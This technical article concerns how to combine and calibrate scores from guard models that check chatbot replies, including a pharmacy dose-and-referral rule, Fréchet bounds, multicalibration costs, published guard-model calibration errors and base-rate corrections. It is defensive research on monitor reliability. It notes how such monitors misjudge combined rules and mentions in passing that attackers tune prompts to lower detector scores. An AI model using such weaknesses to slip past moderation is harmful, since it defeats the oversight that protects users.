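| 0.2 | 0.2 | 340 | 20 | 0.059 | 0 to 0.2 |

In the first row, both detectors are right on 64% of the 500 violations (320 replies) and both are wrong on 4% of the other 500 (20 replies). The true probability of a violation is therefore 320/340 = 0.941, above the supposed ceiling of 0.8. The ceiling is also too low on average. It is 0.8 for 34% of the replies and 0.2 for the rest, which averages 0.404, but half of the replies break the rule. For a rule built with OR, the floor is too high on average, at 0.596, because only half of the replies meet either condition.

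The formula for the bounds is correct, but the inputs are wrong. This chatbot leaves out the referral only when it gives a dose, so a high score for "no referral" is also evidence of a dose. Given both scores of 0.8, each condition has probability 0.941, and the Fréchet bounds from those two numbers are 0.882 and 0.941, which do contain the truth. (Since the conditions always coincide, this is really a case for pooling, and the odds-multiplying rule that Tammet and colleagues describe gives 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 0.941.)

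Conditions rarely coincide perfectly, but a moderate correlation between them is enough to make the combined scores misleading. The next table keeps the base rates at 0.5 and the detectors 80% accurate, with each detector's errors depending only on its own condition. It varies the phi coefficient between the two conditions, computed over all replies.

| φ between the conditions | True probability when both scores are 0.8 (bounds 0.6 to 0.8) | True probability when the scores are 0.8 and 0.2 (bounds 0 to 0.2) |
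|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

When φ is 0.25, the upper bound already fails for replies with one high and one low score. With negative dependence, the lower bound fails instead. Both bounds hold when the conditions are independent, because neither detector's score then helps predict the other detector's condition.

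### Which calibrated scores can coexist

Research on forecasters who predict the same event from different information helps establish how far the truth can be from the bounds. Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions*, call a pair of forecasts coherent if each is the true probability of the event given some source of information. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, study which combinations of forecasts can arise this way.

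In 1995, Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera worked out when two forecasters with a given joint distribution of scores can both be calibrated. Suppose we choose a set of scores for each detector. If both detectors are calibrated, the violations expected from their scores in the two sets cannot add up to more than all the violations plus the replies that fall in both sets, because any violation counted twice is in both. Conversely, both detectors can be calibrated if they have the same average score and this limit holds for every choice of sets.

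The condition limits how often the pharmacy's detectors can disagree. Each detector gives a score of 0.8 to 400 of the 500 replies that contain a dose, so both must give 0.8 to at least 400 + 400 − 500 = 300 of them. By the same count, both must give 0.2 to at least 300 of the replies without a dose, so the detectors agree on at least 60% of all replies. More generally, Arieli and colleagues show that if the base rate is one half and each detector returns r or 1 − r equally often, with r above one half, the detectors must agree on at least a fraction 2r − 1 of cases.

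The counterexample doesn't depend on independent errors. Both detectors return 0.8 for 340 replies, including the same 300 doses, so the violation probability in that group is at least 300/340 = 0.882, however the errors are related. If the detectors agreed on fewer than 75% of replies, the group would have fewer than 375 members, and its violation probability would always exceed the 0.8 ceiling.

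Arieli and colleagues give a more extreme example, taken from earlier work by Gutmann and others. Two detectors return statistically independent scores, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the event occurs exactly when the scores total more than 1. Each detector is calibrated. For instance, when the first returns 0.7, the event occurs if the second returns more than 0.3, which happens 70% of the time. If the pharmacy's detectors behaved like this, a reply with scores of 0.7 and 0.6 would certainly break the rule, although the Fréchet bounds are 0.3 and 0.6.

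The violation probability can also be 0. A chatbot that adds a referral exactly when it gives a dose never breaks the rule, yet two calibrated detectors could still return 0.7 and 0.6 for one of its replies. So if we know only that each detector is calibrated separately, the violation probability for this pair of scores can be anything from 0 to 1. The correlation between the scores doesn't determine it either, because in the example with evenly spread scores the correlation was zero even though the conditions were identical.

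When two detectors score the same condition, these results let us check their calibration without labels. Burdzy and Pitman prove that two calibrated scores can differ by 1 − δ or more in at most 2δ of cases, so if two dose detectors differ by at least 0.9 on more than 20% of replies, at least one is miscalibrated. The average gap between two calibrated scores also can't exceed 2p(1 − p), where p is the base rate, so it is at most about 0.02 when p is 0.01. Passing these checks is only weak evidence of calibration, since two detectors with the same faults would pass easily. No such limits apply to detectors for two conditions with no known connection, because any combination of scores is possible.

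With three or more detectors for one condition, checking every pair isn't enough. Arieli and colleagues give a test based on trading tickets that pay 1 if the condition holds. A calibrated score is a fair price for a ticket, so a dealer who trades at calibrated scores breaks even on average. The detectors can all be calibrated exactly when no trading plan guarantees an average profit. Suppose three independent scores are each spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the dealer sells a ticket at every score above 2/3 and buys one at every score below 1/3. After paying for the tickets bought, the dealer takes in an average of 6/9 per reply, while net payouts average at most 5/9. Three such detectors therefore can't all be calibrated, although any two of them can.

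### What separate calibration does guarantee

Some bounds remain valid without any knowledge of how the detectors are related. A calibrated detector's average score equals the base rate of its condition. If a is the average dose score and b is the average score for "no referral", then across all replies

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(violation) ≤ min(a, b)

For the pharmacy, both averages are 0.5, so the overall violation rate is between 0 and 0.5. The true rate is 0.5. Averaging first and then taking the minimum gives the valid upper bound of 0.5, while taking the minimum for each reply and then averaging gave 0.404, which is too low. The second method can never give a higher result than the first, because the minimum for each reply is no greater than either score. The valid bound needs only Höltgen's broader kind of calibration, in which the scores add up to the number of events, so even a detector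 that is wrong at every individual score may be good enough.

A second bound uses one detector's score at a time. Every violation contains a dose, so

P(violation | dose score is s) ≤ s

Among all replies that score 0.7 for a dose, at most 70% break the rule. Among all replies that score 0.6 for "no referral", at most 60% do. But these limits may not hold for the replies that have both scores, so more than 60% of those could be violations.

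This affects any system that lets a reply through when either score is low. Suppose the pharmacy lets through every reply with at least one score of 0.2. Of the 660 replies it lets through, 180 are violations, or 27%, which is above the Fréchet ceiling of 20%. The rate can't exceed 40%, because violations make up at most 20% of the replies with a low dose score and at most 20% of those with a low no-referral score. In general, with k conditions joined by AND and a threshold of t, the violation rate among the replies let through is at most kt. With two detectors and a threshold of 0.01, that limit is 2%.

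Counting how many replies receive both scores can also help, and it needs no labels. If 1,000 replies score 0.7 for a dose and 900 of these also score 0.6 for "no referral", at most 700 of the 900 can give a dose, so the violation probability for that pair of scores is at most 0.78. If only 600 of the 1,000 had both scores, the count would give no useful limit, since all 600 could give a dose.

### Calibrating the detectors jointly

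The Fréchet bounds apply to individual pairs of scores if the detectors are jointly calibrated, which for the dose rule means that

P(dose | both scores) = dose score

P(no referral | both scores) = no-referral score

Among all replies with the same pair of scores s and t, the conditions then have probabilities s and t, so the bounds calculated from s and t hold for that group. The linear programs for longer rules become valid for individual replies in the same way.

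Statisticians call a closely related property cross-calibration. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) defines one forecast as cross-calibrated with another if its probabilities remain correct after we also condition on the other forecast. Both forecasts concern the same event, so if each is cross-calibrated with the other, they must be identical, because both equal the probability of the event given both forecasts. Jointly calibrated detectors for different conditions can return different scores, but the pharmacy's two detectors would always have to return the same score if they were jointly calibrated. Ruchkin and colleagues make a similar assumption when they bound the errors of combined monitors. They assume that the combined score adds no information about a condition beyond what that condition's own monitor provides.

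To check the dose detector, a team can sort replies into cells by both scores, then compare the share of doses in each cell with the dose score. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that a strict version of this check can require a lot of data. They simulated two forecasters, one of which knew the true probabilities, and divided each one's scores into five ranges, which made 25 cells. The forecaster that knew the probabilities passed if the observed frequency was inside its predicted range in every cell that contained any cases. It passed in only 11% of simulations with 10,000 cases and 85% with a million, because a few cells were almost empty. A test that allowed for sampling error in small cells would be fairer to a good detector, though it would still reveal little about those cells.

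Regression needs far fewer labels. The team can fit

log-odds of a dose = a + b × (log-odds of the dose score) + c × (log-odds of the no-referral score)

Joint calibration requires a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. For the pharmacy's chatbot, the fit would give c = 1, so the second score matters as much as the first. The regression estimates only three constants, so a few hundred labelled replies may be enough to reveal a strong effect, but the regression can miss patterns that don't fit its formula.

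The fitted model can also correct the scores. Shi and colleagues show, in a simplified setting, that a predictor trained on both forecasts is cross-calibrated with the earlier forecast. In their experiments with language models that each saw a different view of a maze, this kind of correction improved the decisions of every model they tested. For the dose rule, the team would fit one model for "dose" and another for "no referral", each using both original scores. If each model gives the true probability of its condition for every pair of original scores, the two new scores are jointly calibrated, because they depend only on that pair.

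Joint calibration takes less labelling than measuring co-occurrence. One set of replies can be labelled only for doses and another only for referrals, as long as both sets come from the same traffic and both detectors have scored both sets. But joint calibration still gives only an interval, which for scores of 0.7 and 0.6 is again 0.3 to 0.6.

### Multicalibration and its cost in labels

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a more general requirement called multicalibration. A team chooses groups, which may overlap, and the detector must be approximately calibrated within each. If the groups are "replies that score 0.8 for no referral", "replies that score 0.2 for no referral" and so on, the result is joint calibration for the dose detector. The team could add groups for other languages, medical topics or known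 types of attack. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were concerned with fairness. For example, a lender's predictions could be calibrated for a whole community while giving every member the same low score, which would hurt those who were likely to repay.

Their algorithm looks for a group and a score where the predictions are wrong, corrects those predictions, and repeats until it finds no large error. In the pharmacy example, 320 of the 340 replies with two scores of 0.8 give a dose, so the algorithm would raise their dose score to 0.941. After similar corrections to the other cells, the dose detector's Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.118, so the detector becomes more accurate as well as better calibrated. Each correction changes which replies share a score, so the next check depends on data the algorithm has already used. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the resulting overfitting with differential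 privacy, a technique that restricts how much any single example can affect the result.

The number of groups adds little to the cost, but small groups and strict accuracy targets are expensive. For Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm, the number of labelled cases grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where α is the permitted error and γ is the share of all cases in the smallest group. Halving the permitted error takes about 45 times as many labels, and making the smallest group a quarter of the size takes eight times as many.

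Later methods are cheaper when the error is an average over scores, as in ECE. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes the best possible rate for one detector. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, report the corresponding result for several averages predicted together, with the error measured in cells defined by all the predictions at once. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates for a permitted error of ε are:

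| Requirement | Labelled cases needed | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, ordinary calibration | 1/ε² | 4 times as many |
| One detector, multicalibrated | 1/ε³ | 8 times as many |
| Two detectors, multicalibrated together | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times as many |
| Thirteen detectors, multicalibrated together | 1/ε¹⁵ | 32,768 times as many |

The last three rows describe the worst case, in which the groups are varied enough to force the detector to make fine distinctions. With no groups, the requirement is easy to meet. Two detectors that always return their base rates are jointly calibrated, and for the pharmacy they would give every reply the valid but unhelpful interval from 0 to 0.5. A small, fixed collection of groups also requires fewer labels than the worst case. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* notes that n groups divide the cases into at most 2ⁿ cells, and that using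 the observed frequency in each cell takes about 2ⁿ/ε² labels.

For the dose rule, dividing each of the two scores into ten ranges makes 100 cells. With 100 labelled replies in each cell, the standard error of a cell's frequency is at most 0.05, so 10,000 labels per condition would be enough if replies were spread evenly across the cells. Real traffic is uneven, so the team would have to oversample the rare cells or merge them. Thirteen detectors with two ranges each would make 8,192 cells and need more than 800,000 labels per condition. A company can avoid most of this labelling by jointly calibrating only the detectors that appear in the same rule.

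## How calibration errors carry through to the result

Joint calibration is never exact, because a team corrects the scores with a finite set of labels and then applies the corrected scores to new replies. To use them, the team has to know how much an error of, say, 0.05 in each score can change the violation probability.

### Errors in products and intervals

Take a group of replies that all receive the scores s for "gives a dose" and t for "no referral". Let the true probabilities in this group be p and q. The error of the product splits into two parts:

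st − pq = t(s − p) + p(t − q)

Since t and p are at most 1, the error in their product is at most the sum of the two scores' errors. In the dose example, if each score is within 0.05 of the truth, the correct product is between 0.65 × 0.55 ≈ 0.36 and 0.75 × 0.65 ≈ 0.49, so the error is at most about 0.07, which is within the limit of 0.10. The same limit holds with more conditions, because we can replace the scores with the true probabilities one at a time, and each replacement changes the product by at most that score's error. It also holds for OR under independence, because that probability is 1 minus a product.

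The sum covers only calibration errors. If the conditions are dependent, their covariance adds a separate error, which was 0.11 for the dose rule at φ = 0.5.

The Fréchet bounds for an AND never fall when one of the probabilities rises. We can widen each score by its error, calculate the lower bound from the lowest values and the upper bound from the highest, and be sure that the resulting interval contains the true probability. For the dose rule, the lower bound is 0.65 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.20 and the upper bound is min(0.75, 0.65) = 0.65. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* extends this to a range of correlations, with the Fréchet bounds as the case where the correlation could be anything from −1 to 1.

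| Dependence between the conditions | Both scores exact | Each score within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.42 | 0.36 to 0.49 |
| φ between 0 and 0.5 | 0.42 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.59 |
| Unknown | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.65 |

For a longer formula, the linear program needs only one change. The probabilities of the worlds with a dose must total between 0.65 and 0.75, instead of exactly 0.7. The interval for the rule that also forbids doses to children then widens from 0.30–0.70 to 0.20–0.75.

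Widening a score by its ECE guarantees nothing about a particular reply, because ECE is an average. Average errors do obey the sum rule, so if two detectors have average errors of 0.05 and 0.08, the product of their scores differs from pq by at most 0.13 on average.

The errors must also be measured with both scores known. Each detector for the pharmacy's chatbot had an ECE of zero when measured alone, but an average error of 0.19 when measured within the four combinations of the two scores.

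### Rare conditions

Errors that look negligible can ruin an estimate when the conditions are rare. Consider a policy with 20 forbidden categories, each present in 0.1% of replies and independent of the others. The probability that a reply contains at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰ = 0.0198

If every detector returns 0.011 instead of 0.001, the same formula gives

1 − 0.989²⁰ = 0.198

The company would expect about 19,800 violations in 100,000 replies and find about 2,000, even though each detector's calibration error is only 0.01, far smaller than the published averages for guard models. This error is within the sum rule's limit of 20 × 0.01 = 0.20, but a limit that large isn't much help when the true value is 0.02. Widening each score by 0.01 and applying the Fréchet bounds gives an interval of 0.001 to 0.42, which contains the true value but is too wide to be much use.

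For rare conditions, the ratio of the score to the true probability is more informative than the difference between them. Each score above is 11 times too high. OR roughly adds rare probabilities, so the combined estimate is too high by a similar factor. AND multiplies probabilities, so the ratios multiply too. The product of two of these scores is 0.000121, which is 121 times the true value of 0.000001.

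A low ECE is weak evidence of good calibration when the condition is rare. *TCE* (2023), which proposes a measure based on statistical tests, criticizes existing metrics because their scale depends on how common the condition is, so a small value may reflect rarity rather than good calibration.

Detecting an elevenfold error takes fairly few labels. Among 1,000 labelled replies that score 0.011, about 11 should meet the condition if the score is right, and about one if the true probability is 0.001. Measuring the probability precisely takes many more labels. The relative standard error of a rare frequency is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of cases found, so a relative standard error of 20% requires about 25 cases, or about 25,000 labelled replies at a frequency of 0.001.

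### The CoCo framework

The rules above use errors measured for each pair of scores, but most teams measure each detector alone. Ruchkin and colleagues derived a bound from separate measurements as part of a framework called CoCo (short for "confidence composition"). CoCo is meant for machines that have been proved safe under stated conditions, for example that the sensors are accurate enough. The user writes the conditions as a logical formula, builds and calibrates a detector for each, then combines the scores into a probability that the proof applies.

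The bound is for two conditions joined by AND, with the product as the composed score. Let e1 and e2 be the detectors' maximum calibration errors, and σ1 and σ2 the standard deviations of their scores. The theorem assumes that

- among cases with the same product, the two conditions are independent
- once a detector's own score is known, the product carries no further information about its condition
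- knowing the product doesn't increase the variance of either score.

Then, unless both errors are enormous,

ECE of the product ≤ σ1σ2 + e1 + e2 + e1e2

With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.3, the bound is 0.09 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0025 ≈ 0.19. If both detectors are perfectly calibrated, it is still 0.09.

The remaining term comes from grouping cases by the product of their two scores. Suppose half the cases with a product of 0.36 have scores of 0.4 and 0.9, and the other half have 0.9 and 0.4. Each condition then has probability 0.65 in the group. If the conditions are independent within the group, as the theorem assumes, both hold in 0.65 × 0.65 = 42% of cases, not 36%. The gap equals the absolute value of the covariance between the two scores in this group, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations.

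The 0.09 is an upper bound, so the actual error from multiplying calibrated scores may be smaller. If the detectors are jointly calibrated and the conditions are independent among cases with the same *pair* of scores, both conditions hold in exactly 36% of this group and the product has no error. The bound is also larger for more informative detectors, because their scores vary more. For example, two infallible detectors that return 1 half the time and 0 otherwise have standard deviations of 0.5, so the bound is 0.25 even though their product is always right.

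Ruchkin and colleagues also bound the error in one direction. Two scores whose product is x must each be at least x, so under the first two assumptions

P(both conditions hold | product is x) ≥ (x − e1)(x − e2)

as long as x is larger than both errors. With errors of 0.05, a product of 0.9 guarantees a probability of at least 0.72, but a product of 0.42 guarantees only 0.14. Ruchkin and colleagues conclude that low outputs of the product should not be trusted to be conservative.

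The AND in CoCo means "safe", so the dangerous mistake is to overstate its probability. A moderation team applying the dose rule, where the AND means "violation", instead needs an upper bound on that probability, which the same reasoning gives. Two scores with a product of 0.42 can have a mean of at most 0.71, the mean of 1 and 0.42. Errors of 0.05 can raise that mean to 0.76, so the violation probability is at most 0.76² ≈ 0.58.

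### Two case studies

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the framework on two simulated machines, each controlled by a neural network. The first was an underpowered car that had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps by first backing up the opposite slope. One detector estimated whether the starting position and sensor noise were in the range the proof covered. The other checked whether the last six observations fitted the equations for the gentler of two possible hills. The second machine was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with a 33% chance that one of its fins would jam.

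Each detector was calibrated with Platt scaling on a random half of the data and tested on the other half, and this was repeated 20 times. The first two rows of the table give each detector's error for its own condition, and the other rows give the error for the conjunction of both conditions.

| Average ECE | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 0.021 | 0.100 |
| Second detector alone | 0.157 | 0.197 |
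| Product | 0.087 | 0.109 |
| Logistic regression on both scores | 0.049 | 0.070 |
| Weighted average | 0.349 | 0.212 |

The product's error was much lower than the theoretical bound. The measured maximum errors were 0.157 and 0.322 for the car, which puts the bound at 0.53 or more before the variance term. The product's error was also lower than the second detector's. This is possible because each score scales down the other's error. When the first score is close to 0, an error in the second hardly changes the product.

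The weighted average did badly, as expected, because it pools scores for two different conditions. Logistic regression, which needs cases labelled for the conjunction, had the lowest ECE on both machines. Its advantage was mostly in average calibration; on the car, its largest bin error was 0.245, against 0.207 for the product, and it ranked cases slightly less well. The underwater results come from only 194 runs, and the difference there (0.109 against 0.070) is not much larger than the variation between the 20 repetitions.

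Ruchkin and colleagues also made the scores more cautious by penalizing overconfidence more heavily during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the product's tendency to overstate safety but raised its ECE from 0.109 to 0.287. For the car, it barely helped because the second detector became less cautious when its score was above 0.9.

A composed score can be accurate for a formula but inaccurate for the outcome the formula represents. The car reached the top in 18% of the cases where its conditions failed, so a low probability for the conditions understated its chance of success. The product's ECE was 0.087 when measured against the conditions and 0.129 when measured against actual success. The same error occurs in moderation when the violation formula doesn't exactly match the written rule. The probability that the rule is broken can differ from the probability that the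 formula is true by as much as the probability that the two disagree.

*Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties over Stochastic Detectors*, an earlier framework from some of the same researchers, predicts a combined monitor's error rates from data on its component detectors. When data was scarce, these predictions were more accurate than estimates from the combined monitor's own output. A team with few labels for a whole rule may therefore get better error estimates by working from well-measured component detectors.

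### How well calibrated safety classifiers are

The calibration errors that go into these formulas are still large for most published safety classifiers. In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that every guard model they tested had an average ECE of at least 11%. Newer comparisons include better-calibrated models, but the results vary widely with the test data.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) drew about 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items, and asked each model to flag each item or leave it. Balancing the classes exposes models that flag everything. The five general-purpose models in the main ranking, all open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.127 to 0.368. The confidence that models stated on a scale of 1 to 10 was better calibrated than the probabilities of their answer tokens, but worse at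 picking out likely mistakes.

Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of benign content, had the highest ECE, at 0.368 overall, 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. Per-class errors alone don't show miscalibration, because even a perfectly calibrated detector has them. If 70 of 100 items that score 0.7 are harmful, the scores are calibrated, but they are 0.3 too low for the harmful items and 0.7 too high for the benign ones. The per-class figures do show that the overall ECE depends heavily on the test set being half harmful. On traffic that is 99% benign and otherwise similar, the same model's ECE would be about 0.7.

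OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five detectors, so someone choosing by ECE alone would have picked it, even though it missed 54% of harmful items, the highest miss rate in the ranking.

Hu also tested four dedicated guard models on six of the benchmarks. Their ECEs were 0.076 for Aegis, 0.092 for WildGuard, 0.155 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.178 for ShieldGemma, while the general-purpose models averaged 0.205. The two lowest ECEs probably understate the error, since Aegis and WildGuard were trained on data that overlaps with two of the benchmarks. Without the overlapping cases, the guards averaged 0.13.

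In the widest recent comparison, from September 2026, Lek and colleagues tested 13 guard models on seven datasets that their own model, LLaDA-Guard, had not trained on. Average ECEs ranged from 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard to 0.258 for a small version of Granite Guardian. ECE also varied widely between datasets. LLaDA-Guard's ECE was 0.019 on one set of responses and 0.160 on OpenAI's moderation data. The small Granite model's ECE was 0.033 on the same set of responses, but 0.654 on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

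A guard model's measured calibration error varies between studies, so a team can't look up a single figure. WildGuard's average error was 0.144 on prompts and 0.188 on responses in tests by Liu and colleagues, 0.109 in those by Lek and colleagues, and 0.092 in Hu's. All of these figures measure the calibration of the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose, so errors in the probability of the condition itself can partly cancel out.

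The lowest recent ECE figures are for a different task, estimating the probability that a partly written reply will end up unsafe. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) let a chatbot write the first few tokens of a reply, sample 16 continuations, and have a trained judge label each one. ProbGuard learns to predict the share judged unsafe from the probabilities that the chatbot gave to alternative tokens. After ten tokens, its ECE averaged 0.037 across nine combinations of chatbot and dataset, with a range of 0.007 to 0.099. The best of 13 other methods averaged 0.131, though most of those were not built to forecast how a reply will end.

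ProbGuard's scores are calibrated to the verdicts of a judge that makes mistakes. On one test set, the judge flagged 94.4% of unsafe replies and 5.8% of safe ones. At those rates, if 1% of continuations were truly unsafe, the judge would flag about 6.7% of them, and a score that matched the judge perfectly would be almost seven times too high. The effect would have been smaller in the evaluation, which used harmful prompts, because unsafe continuations are much more common for such prompts.

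### Correcting for a different base rate

Balanced test sets create a more basic problem. A score calibrated on data that is half harmful is far too high for ordinary traffic.

Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.5 to 1% of harmful replies and 1% of benign ones. In a balanced set, half the replies with this score are harmful, so the score is calibrated. Now take 10,000 replies from traffic where 1% are harmful. One of the 100 harmful replies gets the score, and so do 99 of the 9,900 benign ones. Only 1 in 100 replies with this score is harmful, so a score of 0.5 now corresponds to a probability of 0.01.

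The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Let π be the base rate of harmful replies. The odds that a reply with score s is harmful are

P(s | harmful) / P(s | benign) × π / (1 − π)

If the scores behave the same way within each class, the first fraction doesn't change when the base rate does. Only the second changes, so

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives this adjustment step by step, and *Shift Happens* (2021) gives it for any number of classes. The adjustment can raise or lower a score. In an example from *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), a class grows from half of all cases to 80%, so a score of 0.5 for that class has to become 0.8.

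| Score calibrated on balanced data | Probability if 10% of traffic is harmful | Probability if 1% is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The share of traffic that is harmful has just as strong an effect on real guard models. In Hu's tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 65.5% of harmful items and 4.8% of benign ones, so on balanced data about 93% of its flags were correct. At the same rates, if 1% of traffic were harmful, only 12% of its flags would be correct. Lek and colleagues convert LLaDA-Guard's output into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe text are equally common.

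Each score needs this correction before being combined with others. If two conditions each have a base rate of 1% and both detectors return 0.9 on the balanced scale, multiplying the raw scores gives 0.81, while multiplying the corrected ones gives 0.007.

The correction's weak point is its assumption that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Benchmarks often contain benign items chosen because they look dangerous, and ordinary benign messages are easier to classify. If only 10 of the 9,900 benign replies scored 0.5, instead of 99, then one in 11 replies with that score would be harmful, and the corrected value of 0.01 would be about nine times too low. The assumption also fails for the harmful class when attackers adjust their prompts until the detector's score drops. *Shift Happens* distinguishes a change in base rates from covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs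 changes but the probability of harm for each input does not. If users simply start asking more medical questions, for example, a detector that reports the true probability for each text remains right and should not be corrected.

The correction also requires the new base rate. One can estimate this from unlabelled traffic by starting with a guess, correcting all the scores for it, using their average as the next guess, and repeating. Suppose a detector returns 0.8 for 80% of harmful replies and 20% of benign ones, and 0.2 for all others. If 26% of new traffic scores 0.8, the successive guesses are 0.50, 0.36, 0.27 and 0.22, converging on the correct value of 0.10. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that this kind of procedure reaches the best-fitting base rate. Its results were the best available at the time, provided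 the scores were well calibrated first. The method in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also requires calibrated classifiers.

That requirement is hard to meet when violations are rare. If 21% of benign replies scored 0.8, rather than the expected 20%, the procedure would estimate a base rate of 1.8% when the true rate was 0.1%. Labelling a random sample of current traffic is safer, even though it may take thousands of labels to find a few violations.

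### What temperature scaling repairs

Temperature scaling corrects general overconfidence well. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The best temperatures were between 2.7 and 9.0 and reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Afterwards, five of the six general-purpose models had an ECE of about 0.05 or less. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE fell from 0.368 to 0.118.

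A temperature of 9 changes a score of 0.99 to 0.62. Llama-3.1-8B still flags the same 85% of benign items, but its new scores reflect that those flags are unreliable.

A single temperature can't remove a constant bias towards one answer. Hu found such a bias by exchanging the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On one benchmark, OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of harmful items before the exchange and 2% after it, while its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%. Correcting this bias requires adding a constant, as Platt scaling does. The base-rate correction also adds a constant. Going from balanced data to 1% harmful traffic adds log(1/99), or about −4.6, to the log-odds. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* found that versions of temperature scaling with an added constant for each class gave the best estimates of a new base rate. Liu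 and colleagues tested contextual calibration, which measures a guard model's bias on an input with no content and then offsets it. This method needs no labelled data and worked well for prompts, but temperature scaling was better for responses.

Temperature scaling also cannot separate easy cases from hard ones that receive the same score, and neither can any other function of the score alone. For example, a detector might return 0.99 both for replies that state an explicit dose, where it is right 99% of the time, and for replies such as "take the amount on the label", where it is right 60% of the time. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) shows, in theory and in experiments with noisy labels, that temperature scaling performs worse as the classes overlap more, while a change to the training procedure still worked well. Moderation categories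 overlap wherever raters disagree. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) examines the calibration gaps that remain when scores are compared with the spread of human labels for each item instead of a single correct answer.

Finally, a temperature fitted on one kind of data may not improve calibration on another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that classify satellite images, fitted temperatures on clear images and then added cloud. In one case with heavy cloud, the ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. For a guard model, a new chatbot can be a comparable change in the data. Liu and colleagues ran the original Llama Guard on responses from ten chatbots, and its ECE ranged from 10.5% for Llama 2 to 49.4% for Solar. A company that replaces its chatbot therefore has to measure its detectors' calibration again, even if it keeps the same detectors.

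## Combining several classifiers for the same violation

Companies often run more than one guard model on the same reply. If the models score the same violation, the company has to pool their scores, because there is only one probability to estimate. Suppose two calibrated guard models both return 0.8 for "this reply breaks the dose rule". Common formulas give very different results:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
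|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Average | (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 | 0.8 |
| Probabilistic OR | 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.96 |
| Multiplied odds, base rate 0.5 | 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 | 0.941 |
| Multiplied odds, base rate 0.01 | 4 × 4 × 99 = 1,584 to 1 | 0.9994 |

The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1.

### Why the product and the OR don't fit

Both formulas combine the probabilities of separate events, but these two scores are about a single event. If the guards had scored two unrelated replies, both replies would break the rule with probability 0.64, and at least one would with probability 0.96.

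Suppose 10% of replies break the rule and two guards each return 0.1, so neither score differs from the base rate. If their evidence is independent, the probability of a violation is still 0.1, but multiplying the scores gives 0.01 and combining them with OR gives 0.19. With ten such guards, OR would give 0.65.

The OR formula can still serve as a cautious estimate when both scores are high. Madani, Georg and Ross (2012), in *On Using Nearly-Independent Feature Families for High Precision and Confidence*, proved a bound for cases that two classifiers both flag:

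P(no violation | both flag) ≤ (1 − p1)(1 − p2) / (1 − π)

Here p1 and p2 are the shares of each classifier's flags that are correct, and π is the base rate. The bound assumes that the classifiers' false alarms are independent and that both classifiers flag the same case at least as often as they would by chance. If p1 and p2 are both 0.8 and π is 0.01, the probability that a case flagged by both is a false alarm is at most 0.040, so the violation probability is at least 0.96. Madani and colleagues' measurements on video-game footage supported the bound for an audio classifier paired with a visual one, but not for two text classifiers, whose false alarms coincided too often.

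### The odds rule

Bayes' theorem gives an exact answer under stronger assumptions. As in the base-rate correction, the odds of a violation after one score are b × L, where b is the base-rate odds, π/(1 − π), and L is the score's likelihood ratio, P(score | violation) / P(score | no violation). If two scores with likelihood ratios L1 and L2 are independent among violations, and also independent among harmless replies, then the odds after seeing both are

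b × L1 × L2

A calibrated score already states the odds after seeing that score. If the first score has odds o1, then o1 = b × L1, so L1 = o1/b, and the same holds for the second. Substituting gives

combined odds = o1 × o2 / b = o1 × o2 × (1 − π)/π

Each score already includes the base rate, so multiplying the two scores' odds counts it twice, and dividing by the base-rate odds removes one copy. This is why, for the same scores, a lower base rate makes the combined result higher. When only 1% of replies break the rule, the odds start at 1 to 99, and a score of 0.8 means one guard's evidence has raised them to 4 to 1, a factor of 396. A second guard with the same score and independent evidence raises them by another factor of 396, to 1,584 to 1.

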